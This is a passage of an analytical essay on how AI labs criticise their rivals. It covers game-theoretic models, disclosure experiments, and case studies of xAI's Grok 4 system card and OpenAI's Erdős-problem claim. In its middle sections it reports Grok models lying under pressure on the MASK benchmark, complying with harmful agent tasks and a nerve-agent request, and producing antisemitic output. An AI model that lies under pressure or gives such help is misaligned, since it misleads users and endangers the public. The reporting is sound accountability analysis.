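Labs come close to meeting this condition for released models, because both the developer and any competitor with ordinary customer access can run a wide range of tests on them. Labs do not meet it for unreleased models, computer security or the thoroughness of internal testing, because only the developer can produce evidence about these. Theory therefore gives more support to published tests of a rival's product than to claims about what happens inside the company.

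### Why rivals keep quiet about shared faults

When two labs have opposed interests, their criticism of each other can reveal a fault that only one of them has. If both labs have the fault, they may both prefer that nobody mentions it.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that labs A and B have 1,000 customers each. If A reveals a fault that only B has, 100 of B's customers leave and 80 of them move to A. If people find out that A has the same fault, B's customers have no reason to move to A, and A loses 100 of its own. Let q be the chance that people find the same fault in A. A's expected gain in customers from revealing B's fault is 80 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, which is positive only if q is below about 44%.

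Once A has attacked, B has good reason to point out that A has the same fault. If outsiders can easily verify this, q will be high and A should keep quiet. If A can hide the fault, criticising B may still benefit A, even though it is hypocritical.

Silence from a rival is then much less reassuring than the table suggested. Suppose that, for a fault both labs would share, the rival speaks up with probability 0.1 if the fault exists and 0.02 if it does not. A reader who thought the fault was 30% likely should still think it 28% likely after the rival stays silent. Readers who take the absence of criticism as a sign of safety will be wrong most often about problems common to the whole industry.

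A lab can escape this trap by fixing its own fault before criticising the other lab. If the repair costs as much as 50 customers are worth, lab A still gains the equivalent of 30 customers. This small-scale race to the top works when repairs are cheap. If the repair costs more than 80 customers are worth, neither lab gains by going first, and both may leave the fault unfixed and stay silent. Safety frameworks followed this pattern, as more labs published them but the more burdensome promise to delay did not spread.

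Gabaix and Laibson's *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* describes another reason for silence, which applies even when the critic is innocent of the fault. A firm might warn customers about a competitor's hidden charges, such as expensive printer ink, in the hope of winning them over. But customers who can easily buy other ink may simply keep the competitor's cheap printer, so the firm gains nothing from the warning. Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". Similarly, a business that learns a rival lab's model is easy to manipulate might add its own filters and keep using the model. The comparison is weaker for dangers to the public, which a customer cannot filter out, but customers who are not at risk also have less reason to switch.

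Marks's admission that Anthropic's own release practices had problems is one of the cases that seem to contradict the argument about shared faults. However, he was criticising xAI for publishing no safety report at all, a fault Anthropic did not share. A theory of commercial incentives also fits a company's official statements better than a researcher's personal post.

The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's public models in 2025 are a better counterexample, because they could reveal weaknesses in both companies' products. Felstead says one reason for such tests is to avoid the blind spots of individual labs. An exchange changes the calculation above because each lab lets the other expose its weaknesses in return for doing the same. Neither expects to fall behind, and both can take credit for openness. Such tests can reveal faults that labs share, but only if those labs agree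 to take part.

Anthropic's general warnings about AI are harder to reconcile with the theory, since they concern dangers that its own models might pose. But a warning about future systems, sincere or not, gives customers little reason to cancel a subscription today. The theory should therefore predict only that competitors will avoid publicising specific, current faults in the kind of product they also sell.

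They may still discuss such faults privately. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an arrangement to share information, though Felstead notes that very few details of how it works are public. He lists the members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not xAI, so xAI's critics could not have used that channel.

### When blame makes labs safer

Criticism can punish a lab as well as inform readers. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three authors were at OpenAI, analyses why labs might neglect safety even if they would all prefer not to. If speed brings a large enough advantage, each lab has a reason to cut its safety spending, and the others then do the same to keep up. They all end up in about the same position in the race, but with more dangerous products.

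The authors treat this as a game in which each lab either cooperates, by developing AI responsibly, or defects. Here is a version with invented payoffs, showing what one lab receives:

| | Other lab is careful | Other lab cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **This lab is careful** | 6 | 0 |
| **This lab cuts corners** | 8 | 2 |

A lab scores higher by cutting corners whatever the other lab does. It gets 8 instead of 6 if the other lab is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if the other lab cuts corners too. Both labs therefore cut corners and get 2 each, although they would each have got 6 if both had been careful.

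Now let a careful lab publicly criticise a careless one, at a cost to the careless lab of x in lost customers and recruits. When both labs cut corners, neither criticises the other, because they share the fault. If p is the probability that the other lab will be careful, Askell and colleagues' rule for when cooperation is rational gives:

6 × p > (8 − x) × p + 2 × (1 − p)

This simplifies to p × x > 2. Blame that lowers a lab's payoff by less than 2 never changes its choice. If blame lowers the payoff by 3, a lab does better by being careful as long as it is more than 67% confident that the other lab will be careful too. If blame lowers it by 4, the threshold is 50%. Once both labs are careful and expect each other to remain so, neither gains by cutting corners. But cutting corners is also stable if each lab expects the other to do it.

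Criticism can affect both the penalty for cutting corners (x) and each lab's confidence that the other will be careful (p). Suppose the penalty is 3 and each lab is 75% confident in the other. The product is 2.25, which is high enough that both are careful. Then one lab publicly attacks the other's motives. The criticised lab concludes that its rival no longer trusts it and will probably stop being careful, so its confidence in the rival drops to 60%. The product falls to 1.8, and cutting corners becomes the better option for the criticised lab, although the penalty hasn't changed. Askell and colleagues describe this kind of spiral, in which one company's loss of trust makes the other trust it less. They list criticism among the social incentives that could encourage safe conduct, but also warn that needlessly adversarial rhetoric can become self-fulfilling. This is a practical concern because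 OpenAI and Anthropic distrust each other.

Accuracy also matters for deterrence, because a lab that expects criticism whatever it does has little reason to improve. Suppose a lab is certain that its rival will be careful, but the rival makes uncheckable accusations at the rates in the opening example. A careless lab is blamed 90% of the time and a careful one 50% of the time. Good conduct reduces the expected penalty by only 0.4 × x, so the penalty for being blamed, x, must exceed 5 to deter carelessness. With checkable claims, the careful lab is blamed only 2% of the time, and a penalty of about 2.3 is enough.

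Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real companies have more than two options, since they can be careful to different degrees. Companies can also neglect safety unintentionally or disagree about whether someone has broken an understanding. This is a reason to criticise clear lapses, such as a missing system card, rather than make general charges of recklessness. They also note that some forgiveness is valuable when labs deal with each other repeatedly, because it stops a single mistake from starting a cycle of retaliation. A critic can give the other lab a way to regain trust by naming a specific remedy instead of attacking its character.

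A closer race makes it harder for blame to deter labs from cutting corners. If the reward for being the only lab to do so rises from 8 to 10, blame must reduce that reward by more than 4, even when the labs trust each other completely.

Labs no longer need to trust each other, however, if someone punishes careless labs even when all of them are careless. In the game, a punishment of x reduces the payoff when both cut corners from 2 to 2 − x. If x is greater than 2, being careful is the better choice whatever a lab expects its rival to do. A regulator or an independent critic could credibly impose this punishment, but competitors could not, because they would be condemning their own conduct. Askell and colleagues note that the American nuclear industry's own inspection body generally has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme of self-regulation. They suggest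 this may be because the nuclear body has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose meaningful sanctions.

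## Experiments on how people judge interested critics

Disclosing a conflict of interest helps readers only if they adjust their trust by about the right amount and the disclosure doesn't change what the critic says. Psychologists have tested both conditions, mostly with advisers and clients. Often neither condition held, but disclosure worked better where the audience could catch a lie.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

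Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested disclosure with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail. The 147 participants, all Carnegie Mellon University students, were either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined six jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and then guessed its value.

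Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but two other groups earned more when the estimator guessed too high. For one of those two groups, the estimator saw a bold note about this incentive under the adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

| | No conflict | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
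|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's average suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Excess over adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Gap between suggestion and estimator's guess | $3.61 | $5.17 | $7.64 |
| Estimator's average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Conflicted advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when their conflict was disclosed, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Their suggestions rose by $4, but estimators who knew about the conflict set their estimates about $2.50 further from the suggestions, a change that was not statistically significant. The estimators' errors grew by about 0.8 standard deviations.

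Cain and his co-authors offer two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. Advisers may exaggerate strategically, because they expect the audience to discount what they say. They may also feel morally licensed to exaggerate, because they have warned the audience.

Students in the coin experiment tended to underestimate the value of the coins in the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth, and ignoring it could make a guess worse. Cain's second experiment avoided this flaw by asking 261 people about the sale prices of real houses, with the same adviser and estimator paired for four rounds. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000 on average. Conflicted advisers suggested $236,137 when the conflict was not disclosed and $255,394 when it was.

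*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) extended this work with a house-price study, in which advisers exaggerated more after disclosure. Sunita Sah found the same effect when she directly replicated the study in 2019. Like the original researchers, she found little or no evidence that disclosure changed recipients' guesses or made them discount the advice more. When she combined the two studies, however, recipients earned less with disclosure than without. The effect on advisers is therefore better established than the effect on recipients.

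Even a blunt warning that a source is biased may not stop it from influencing people. Cain describes an experiment in which 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, or too low. The figures still strongly influenced their answers, and the warnings made no significant difference. An accusation that a rival lab is reckless may similarly influence readers who have decided not to trust the accuser.

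### When disclosure helps

*Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that disclosure works better when advisers can refuse the conflict of interest. Advisers knew how many dots were filled in on a large grid. Their partners saw only a small part of the grid and earned $5 for guessing within 10 dots of the truth. In the first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the partner guessed too high. Advice exceeded the true number by an average of 92 dots with disclosure and 29 without. Partners who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less (2.98 out of 5, compared with 3.48), but their guesses were still 100 dots too high, compared with 14 for partners who did not know.

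In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose to earn money for accuracy instead. Without disclosure, 63% chose the conflict of interest, but only 33% did when they would have to disclose it. With disclosure, the average bias fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of partners who guessed correctly rose from 14% to 35%. A third experiment, with 248 pairs, added voluntary disclosure, which worked almost as well as compulsory disclosure. Every adviser who had refused the conflict chose to say so.

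An AI researcher cannot stop working for a lab just to write a post, so the first experiment is closer to their situation. Disclosure rules would do more good if they persuaded labs to leave some criticism to people with no stake in the result. It is less certain whether disclosing would make the researcher exaggerate. In the second experiment, advisers who had chosen the conflict did not give significantly more biased advice when they had to disclose it. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people feel licensed to exaggerate mainly when they could not have avoided the conflict. Lab employees chose their employer, so they may behave like these advisers, but the finding comes from a comparison of only 48 advisers.

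*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviewed other experiments in which disclosure reduced bias. Koch and Schmidt found this effect when audiences received feedback and advisers could form reputations, and Church and Kuang found it when audiences could punish bad advice. In Sah's *Conflict of interest disclosure as a reminder of professional norms* (2019), disclosure reduced bias when advisers thought the norm was to put clients first, and increased it when they thought the norm was to put themselves first.

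Cain and Banker object that these experiments made lying unrealistically obvious. Koch and Schmidt, for example, told advisers the true value to within a narrow range. Many advisers gave a figure outside that range, and feedback then exposed them. A doctor with financial ties to a drug company usually believes their own advice, and patients can't prove otherwise.

Cain was defending his own earlier research, but his distinction is useful for judging cross-lab criticism. If a critic says a rival has published no system card, the case resembles the experiments in which disclosure helped, because anyone can expose the claim if it is false. Accusing a rival of having a reckless culture is more like giving advice about the coin jars, because the critic can exaggerate without anyone being able to prove it, and perhaps without noticing.

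### How much readers discount a conflict

Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025), in *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, surveyed academic economists and 1,500 American adults. Participants read about a research finding, rated how much they believed it and then learned of a conflict of interest, whose details the researchers varied at random. For findings in economics, trust fell by 34% among the public, 29% among ordinary economists and 25% among leading ones. The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the exact figures, which depend on how the researchers converted verbal answers into numbers. For example, they counted "somewhat" less trust as a 20% fall.

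The size of the payment made little difference. Trust fell by 37% when the author had received a $10,000 consulting fee and by 44% when the fee was $1 million. If readers treat AI critics the same way, they will discount a researcher's post almost as much as an essay by a founder whose stake is two thousand times larger.

Control over the evidence affected trust more. Trust fell by 52% when the company that supplied the data kept the right to review the paper, but rose by 12% when it had waived that right. A lab that tests a rival's model could therefore make its report more credible if both companies gave up any power to block the results.

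Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, varied the interests of a critic rather than those of the person making a claim, as Barrios and colleagues had done. This is closer to the situation of AI researchers who criticise rival labs. Participants read 16 short news articles in which one scientist made a claim and another called it debatable. Some critics had a stake, such as a job at a maker of weight-loss pills, and some worked outside the relevant field. The researchers ran the experiment with 105 students, 110 people online and 105 members of the Australian public.

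Students' trust in the original scientist averaged 6.32 out of 10 when the critic had a conflict of interest and 6.05 when the critic had none, a small difference of 0.15 standard deviations. The critic's expertise had a larger effect, of 0.39 standard deviations. The paper's abstract contradicts the first result, saying that the conflict affected students' belief in the claim but not their trust in the scientist. In the other two groups, people largely ignored the conflict but still responded to expertise. A researcher who criticises a rival lab usually has both the expertise and the conflict, so on this evidence many readers would give the criticism nearly full weight.

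### Companies that criticise competitors

*Comparative versus noncomparative advertising* (Grewal, Kavanoor and colleagues, 1997), a meta-analysis of marketing studies, found that advertisements comparing a product with a rival's attracted more attention, made people more aware of the brand and increased purchases. However, people found the source of these advertisements less believable. The French edition, *Publicité comparative versus non comparative* (1998), adds that new brands seem to gain most when they compare themselves with established ones.

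Del Barrio‐García and Luque‐Martínez (2003) found a similar pattern among 720 Spanish consumers. The more intense the comparison, the less people believed it and the more counter-arguments they raised, which lowered their intention to buy. Lesser-known brands still benefited. A small AI lab may therefore gain customers by attacking a famous one even if readers doubt the criticism, so commercial success is poor evidence that the criticism was credible.

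The advantage is not universal. *Comparative advertising effectiveness in Latin America* reports an experiment in Chile in which comparative advertisements were no more effective than non-comparative ones, whether for market leaders or for other brands. Its authors suspect that people disbelieved the advertisements partly because the practice was unfamiliar there. Beard, in *The Effectiveness of Comparative Versus Non-Comparative Advertising*, advises companies not to name competitors when it is critical that people believe the message.

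Believability also seems to depend on whether buyers can check the claim. In *Comparative Versus Noncomparative Advertising* (2000), comparative advertisements seemed less believable than noncomparative ones for features buyers could judge only through use, but about equally believable for features they could verify before purchase. This fits the theoretical prediction that a rival loses less credibility when its claim can be checked.

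These studies measure what a company loses by naming a rival. They don't measure what it loses by being self-interested, because an advertisement that only praises the company's own product is just as self-interested. For AI labs, the closest comparison is between an official statement that criticises a competitor and one that only describes the lab's own safety work.

### Arguing against one's own interest

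Audiences tend to find people more credible when they speak against their own interest, as researchers do when they praise a competitor or fault their employer. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966), Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave participants arguments attributed to a convicted criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal was highly persuasive when he argued for giving the courts more power, but unpersuasive when he argued for giving them less. Cain cites a 2005 study by Mercer which found that managers who disclosed bad news about future earnings also gained credibility, at least in the short term.

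Marks may likewise have made his criticism of xAI more persuasive by admitting that Anthropic's release practices had problems. A calculating critic could admit a minor fault for that reason, so readers should give more credit for admissions that could harm the critic, for example by losing them a customer or their manager's goodwill. Readers also need to know a critic's interest to recognise a statement that goes against it, so a researcher who praises a rival has a good reason to disclose where they work.

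### Applying the results to posts by AI researchers

None of these experiments asked people to judge an AI researcher's criticism of a competing lab. To test how a critic's stake affects people's judgement of such criticism, researchers would have to show people the same accusation from a competitor's employee and from someone with no stake. A survey that only measured public trust in AI companies could not test this.

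Many readers of a post about system cards work in AI, so they can check more of the claims, but they may be too forgiving of conflicts of interest they share. Barrios and colleagues asked economists how much they trusted a trading-strategy study whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees. Trust fell by 36% among specialists in industrial organisation, who study competition between firms, but by only 15% among financial economists. The researchers suspect that people acknowledge bias in others more readily than in close colleagues.

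Experts may also discount work by people with conflicts of interest less than they say they would. Lab Manager reported a study by researchers at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard and other institutions in which disclosing conflicts of interest had no effect on how journal reviewers judged papers.

Researchers on X also post under their own names for years, whereas participants in the coin and house experiments interacted for at most six rounds. Feedback in the last three coin rounds did not help estimators, though Cain warns against concluding much from so few rounds. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy gave advisers reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Reputation can restrain a critic only if readers eventually learn who was right, which may never happen with claims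 about a lab's internal culture.

Some of the harm that psychologists have found from disclosing conflicts of interest in face-to-face advice probably does not apply to public posts. *The burden of disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found in six experiments that disclosure could lower trust in advice while increasing the pressure to follow it. *Insinuation Anxiety* (2018), by the same researchers, explores one reason for this pressure, which is that people worry that rejecting the advice will look like an accusation. Cain and Banker note that people comply less when they can quietly ignore an adviser, as anyone reading a public post can.

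A critic's profile often names their employer, so an explicit disclosure adds less information than it did in the laboratory. It may still be necessary, because readers can overlook an affiliation. The articles in van Antwerpen and colleagues' study also revealed the conflict only through the critic's affiliation, and most participants paid it little attention. But disclosure can also increase trust. In a field study and five experiments with blog posts, readers trusted bloggers more when the post contained a short, clear disclosure, because they took it as a sign of expertise. "I work at a competitor" could have the same effect, since readers could infer that the critic knows how a lab works.

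## Criticism that outsiders could check: Grok 4 and the Erdős problems

In laboratory experiments, disclosure worked best when the audience could catch a false claim. Two disputes in 2025 came close to that condition. In July, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card. In October, a mathematician and senior figures at two rival labs objected when OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a card and look up the solutions to the problems, and the critics were right about the central fact both times. But xAI had several reasons besides the criticism to start publishing safety documents, whereas OpenAI's staff had no obvious reason to withdraw their claim other than being shown it was wrong.

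### The launch and the posts

On 8 July 2025, the Grok chatbot on X praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, xAI blamed three of its instructions to Grok, which told it not to worry about offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted the company's apology for the "horrific behavior".

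xAI launched Grok 4 the next day as "the world's smartest artificial intelligence", according to *Grok 4 Various Things*, a review of the model. A system card for Grok 4 would not have prevented the antisemitic posts, because they came from an earlier version. The new model had related faults, however. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and picked up the "MechaHitler" meme. When they asked what it thought, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said. xAI changed Grok's instructions to stop both and published the details.

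Barak posted about a week after the launch, insisting that "it's not about competition". Al-Sibai quoted much of his post in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. Readers could easily confirm that xAI had published no card, and could just as easily question Grok to test his claim that it gave advice on chemical weapons, drugs and suicide methods. His complaint about xAI's companion chatbots would take research to settle. He acknowledged what he could not know, writing that it was "unclear if any safety training was done".

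Marks called the missing documentation "reckless". Al-Sibai's article reports Marks's concession about other labs but mentions only Google and OpenAI, not Anthropic, so its readers missed the part that went against his own interest.

TechCrunch quoted Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI and was by then working independently. He was concerned that AI companies across the industry were not following standard safety practices, and said that governments and the public deserved to know how the companies were handling the risks.

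### Whether xAI had tested the model

Accounts differ on whether xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon or break into a computer system. Some commentators said it had not. Al-Sibai raised the possibility that xAI had done no safety research at all, but also reported that Hendrycks called the claim that it had run no dangerous-capability tests "false". Nolan reported that Hendrycks said xAI had run the tests, although Hendrycks gave no details of the results.

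He did not contradict the critics' main complaint. Barak had written that there was no information about such tests. Marks wrote that other labs at least did something to assess safety and document their findings, and that "xAI does not". That could mean that xAI had run no tests or had documented none. Marks also wondered "what evals they ran, whether they were done properly", which suggests he meant the second.

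Hendrycks had little money at stake. He advised xAI for a symbolic salary of $1 and held no equity, according to a conference biography, SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025). But he had a professional interest, since he was xAI's safety adviser and had helped create several of the tests it used. The references in xAI's first system card list him as a co-author of three: MASK, the honesty test; AgentHarm, which measures whether a model will carry out harmful tasks; and the Virology Capabilities Test.

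That card, which xAI published in August, includes scores on biology, chemistry and hacking. These scores make Hendrycks's statement more plausible, but the card contains no test dates, so readers still cannot tell whether xAI ran the tests before the launch.

### The charge of double standards

Three months before Barak's post, his own employer had released a model with no system card. Google had released a model before its card was ready.

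| Model | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Six weeks later |

The comparison with Google is awkward for the critics because Grok 4 had been out for about a week when Barak and Marks posted, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card a week after its release either. But xAI had a different record. Nolan noted that the company had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing any safety tests, and it did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card for Grok 4 existed. Readers therefore had reason to expect that Google would publish a card late and that xAI would not publish one at all.

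OpenAI's excuse for GPT-4.1, that it was not a frontier model, has some basis. In July 2023, several leading companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on major new models more powerful than the best then available. GPT-4.1 was not one of these, and OpenAI did publish a card for o3, a stronger model it released the same week. xAI had not made that promise, but it had agreed to be transparent about its risk assessments when it signed the Seoul commitments. It had also advertised its model as the smartest in the world, so it could hardly argue that the model was too weak to need a report. But each company decides which of its own models are at the frontier, so any of them could use OpenAI's excuse.

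In *AI #131 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi thought Google had broken its safety pledges with Gemini 2.5 Pro. He was also scathing about xAI, so criticising one company did not require excusing the other.

This weakens Marks's description of publication as a practice "followed by other major AI labs", because two of the biggest had recently departed from it, but it doesn't affect the claim that xAI had published no card. The charge is also stronger against Barak than against Marks. Barak praised other labs by name for publishing cards, and neither Nolan nor Al-Sibai quotes him mentioning GPT-4.1. Marks acknowledged problems at both OpenAI and his own company.

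### What xAI published in August

On 20 August 2025, xAI published its first system card and a new safety framework. The framework (xAI, 2025) sets two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It must also lie on fewer than half the questions in the MASK benchmark.

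MASK compares two answers from the same model. The tester first gives the model a reason to lie, for example by telling it to promote a zoo and then asking, as a tourist, whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The tester then asks about the mammoths in a neutral setting to find out what the model believes. If the model has a consistent belief and its answer under pressure contradicts that belief, MASK counts that answer as a lie.

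xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 lied 43% of the time. This was within a limit that xAI published on the same day as the score. The other 57% of answers were not all honest, because evading the question or having no consistent belief does not count as lying.

The results on dangerous knowledge supported the critics' view that such results mattered. On the virology test, the version of Grok 4 for software developers scored 60% and the web version 71%, compared with 22.1% for human experts. Both versions also beat experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI called biology its area of highest concern. To prevent misuse, it relied on filtering out certain requests and on safety rules in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. With these measures, xAI reported, Grok 4 answered at most 1% of a large set of harmful questions,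 even when testers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round safeguards. But it still complied with 14% of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm. The card has no score for the SecureBio test, so readers could not check whether Grok 4 met the first of xAI's two conditions.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the watchdog site AI Lab Watch, examined both documents. He does not work for a competitor, so this was not cross-lab criticism. He objected to the use of MASK and pointed out that xAI did not mention asking anyone to try to break its safeguards. A model that refuses a fixed list of questions may still comply when a user persists. He also found that about a week after publication Grok 4 still complied with a plain request for instructions to make a nerve agent, although it refused soon afterwards.

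AI Lab Watch also disputed xAI's claim that its security could stop a motivated non-state actor, such as a criminal group, from stealing critical model information. On the day xAI made that claim, news broke that the company had accidentally published hundreds of thousands of Grok conversations. The next week, Musk said an engineer had taken xAI's entire code. Stein-Perlman suggested that xAI let an auditor inspect its security and comment publicly without revealing sensitive details.

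He also noticed that xAI had edited the card without changing its date. The card originally credited the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with testing Grok 4's hacking ability. Within two days xAI removed the institute's name but kept the reassuring conclusion about "third-party testing". The reason is unknown, but readers could no longer tell who had done the test.

xAI broke its own release rule about a week after publishing it. It released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that lied on 71.9% of the MASK questions, well above the 50% limit. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because few people would use the model as a general assistant, and that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4. The framework allowed no such exceptions. The Information reported the violation after Stein-Perlman had pointed it out, and quoted his complaint that xAI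 was "trying to do so quietly". xAI had published the score, though it did not acknowledge that the score broke its rule. A month earlier, nobody outside the company could have caught this violation, because xAI had published neither a final rule nor a system card.

### xAI's record since then

On 31 December 2025, the day before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI (2025) updated its framework to cover catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The August version had concentrated on weapons or cyberattacks that could cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage. The law sets a lower threshold for casualties.

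xAI was also publishing more about its models. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), from April, the company described safety tests throughout the model's training. It had also let outside evaluators test an early version to see which requests it refused. That is a clear improvement on the launch of Grok 4, though letting outsiders test refusals reveals little about the model's other risks or the company's security.

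These documents did not improve xAI's reputation with outside graders. Axios reported that xAI fell from fourth place to seventh in the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index and received a failing grade. The fall may partly reflect improvement by other companies, since Meta moved up from sixth to fourth. xAI also did not answer the institute's survey, so it may have lost credit for safety work it never described.

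The same graders found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. In the year after the Grok 4 dispute, xAI adopted more of the reporting practices its critics had demanded, while the critics' employers backed away from much stricter promises.

### What else could have moved xAI

xAI had promised a new framework before anyone criticised Grok 4. In February 2025 it published a draft and said an updated version would follow within three months. It missed that deadline by about two months before Barak posted, and then published the framework roughly five weeks after his post. The timing is consistent with criticism having hurried the company along, but xAI might also simply have been finishing late work.

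European regulation is the strongest alternative explanation for the August documents. The EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and xAI had just agreed to follow the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice, which requires a safety framework and model reports. In the card, xAI mentioned that Grok 4 was available to customers in the EU. However, models already on the European market had until 2027 to comply, and the code mainly covers what companies send to regulators. Regulation therefore better explains why xAI would write such documents than why it would publish them in full that month.

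Customers are a less convincing explanation. In mid-July, xAI announced a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million and said that any federal agency could now buy its products. A government buyer might well want safety documents, but the department awarded this contract when xAI had no system card. It gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

California's SB 53 probably influenced xAI's December framework more than its August one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law at the end of September, after xAI had published its first card. By December, xAI faced a legal deadline and would have had good reason to revise its framework even if no competitor had complained.

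Rivals were far from the only critics. *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) describes tests run on 10 and 11 July and had noted by 15 July that xAI had added simple keyword filters. The Barak and Marks posts were drawing press attention at about that time, so they are unlikely to have prompted this first fix. The posts' influence on the later system card cannot be separated from that of independent testers and journalists.

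Cross-lab criticism probably added to the pressure on xAI to publish a card in August. Barak and Marks asked for a specific document, their jobs made the story newsworthy, and xAI produced the document within weeks. The evidence that their criticism made Grok safer is much weaker.

| Complaint in July 2025 | What happened by April 2026 |
|---|---|
| No system card | xAI published cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4.20 |
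| No information about dangerous-capability tests | xAI published scores for Grok 4, but no test dates |
| Grok gave dangerous advice | xAI added filters and new instructions, but Grok 4 still gave some dangerous advice in late August |
| Companion chatbots worsened emotional dependence | xAI did not address this in the Grok 4 card |

xAI's response was most complete where the complaint was easiest to check and cheapest to fix. Publishing a card takes staff time, but a company can do it without changing the model. Making safeguards hold up against determined users is continuing work, and outsiders see the results only when someone tries to break them. Grok Code Fast 1 is the clearest evidence that publication and conduct can diverge, since xAI released the model despite a score that its week-old framework prohibited.

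The card did contribute to one apparent improvement in conduct. In it, xAI claimed that Grok 4 refused almost all harmful requests, which gave Stein-Perlman something to test. He showed that the claim was wrong, and soon afterwards the model began refusing his nerve-agent request. If his test prompted that change, the July critics helped indirectly by demanding a document whose claims he could check.

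### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, rivals criticised OpenAI in a dispute about mathematical problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of these problems, with references to papers that solve them. It contained 1,103 problems at the time, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI claimed a math breakthrough this weekend only to be smacked down*.

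OpenAI's claim became stronger as its staff repeated it. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts that Mark Sellke, a mathematician, wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made significant partial progress on eleven more. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Sellke was right that the Erdős problems website listed the ten as open, but Weil was wrong to say they were previously unsolved.

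Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", according to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025). An "open" listing on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the episode "embarrassing", and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, joked that OpenAI had fallen for its own hype. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's researchers admitted the mistake and deleted most of the original posts. The dispute lasted about a weekend, compared with the six weeks between Grok 4's launch and its system card.

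The cause of this correction is much easier to identify. Almost immediately after Bloom disputed the claim, OpenAI's staff withdrew that exact claim, and no law, customer or earlier promise required them to. The correction was also easier to make. Weil had to delete a post and accept some embarrassment, whereas xAI had to compile test results that revealed the extent of its model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Withdrawing the claim also fully resolved the problem, while publishing a system card leaves open whether the model is safe.

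Bloom, who did not speak for a competing lab, deserves most of the credit. He knew what "open" meant on his own website and could explain what GPT-5 had found. Hassabis and LeCun added publicity, and perhaps some pressure, but no evidence. A reader who ignored both because they worked for OpenAI's competitors would have reached the same conclusion about the ten problems.

Such a reader might also have formed a fairer view of GPT-5. Finding a forgotten proof is useful when the relevant papers are scattered and use different terms for the same idea. The Decoder noted that the leading mathematician Terence Tao considered this kind of literature search the most immediate use of AI in mathematics. Weil exaggerated a real result, and OpenAI's rivals had no commercial reason to point out that it was real.

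## Criticism of judgement and motive: OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

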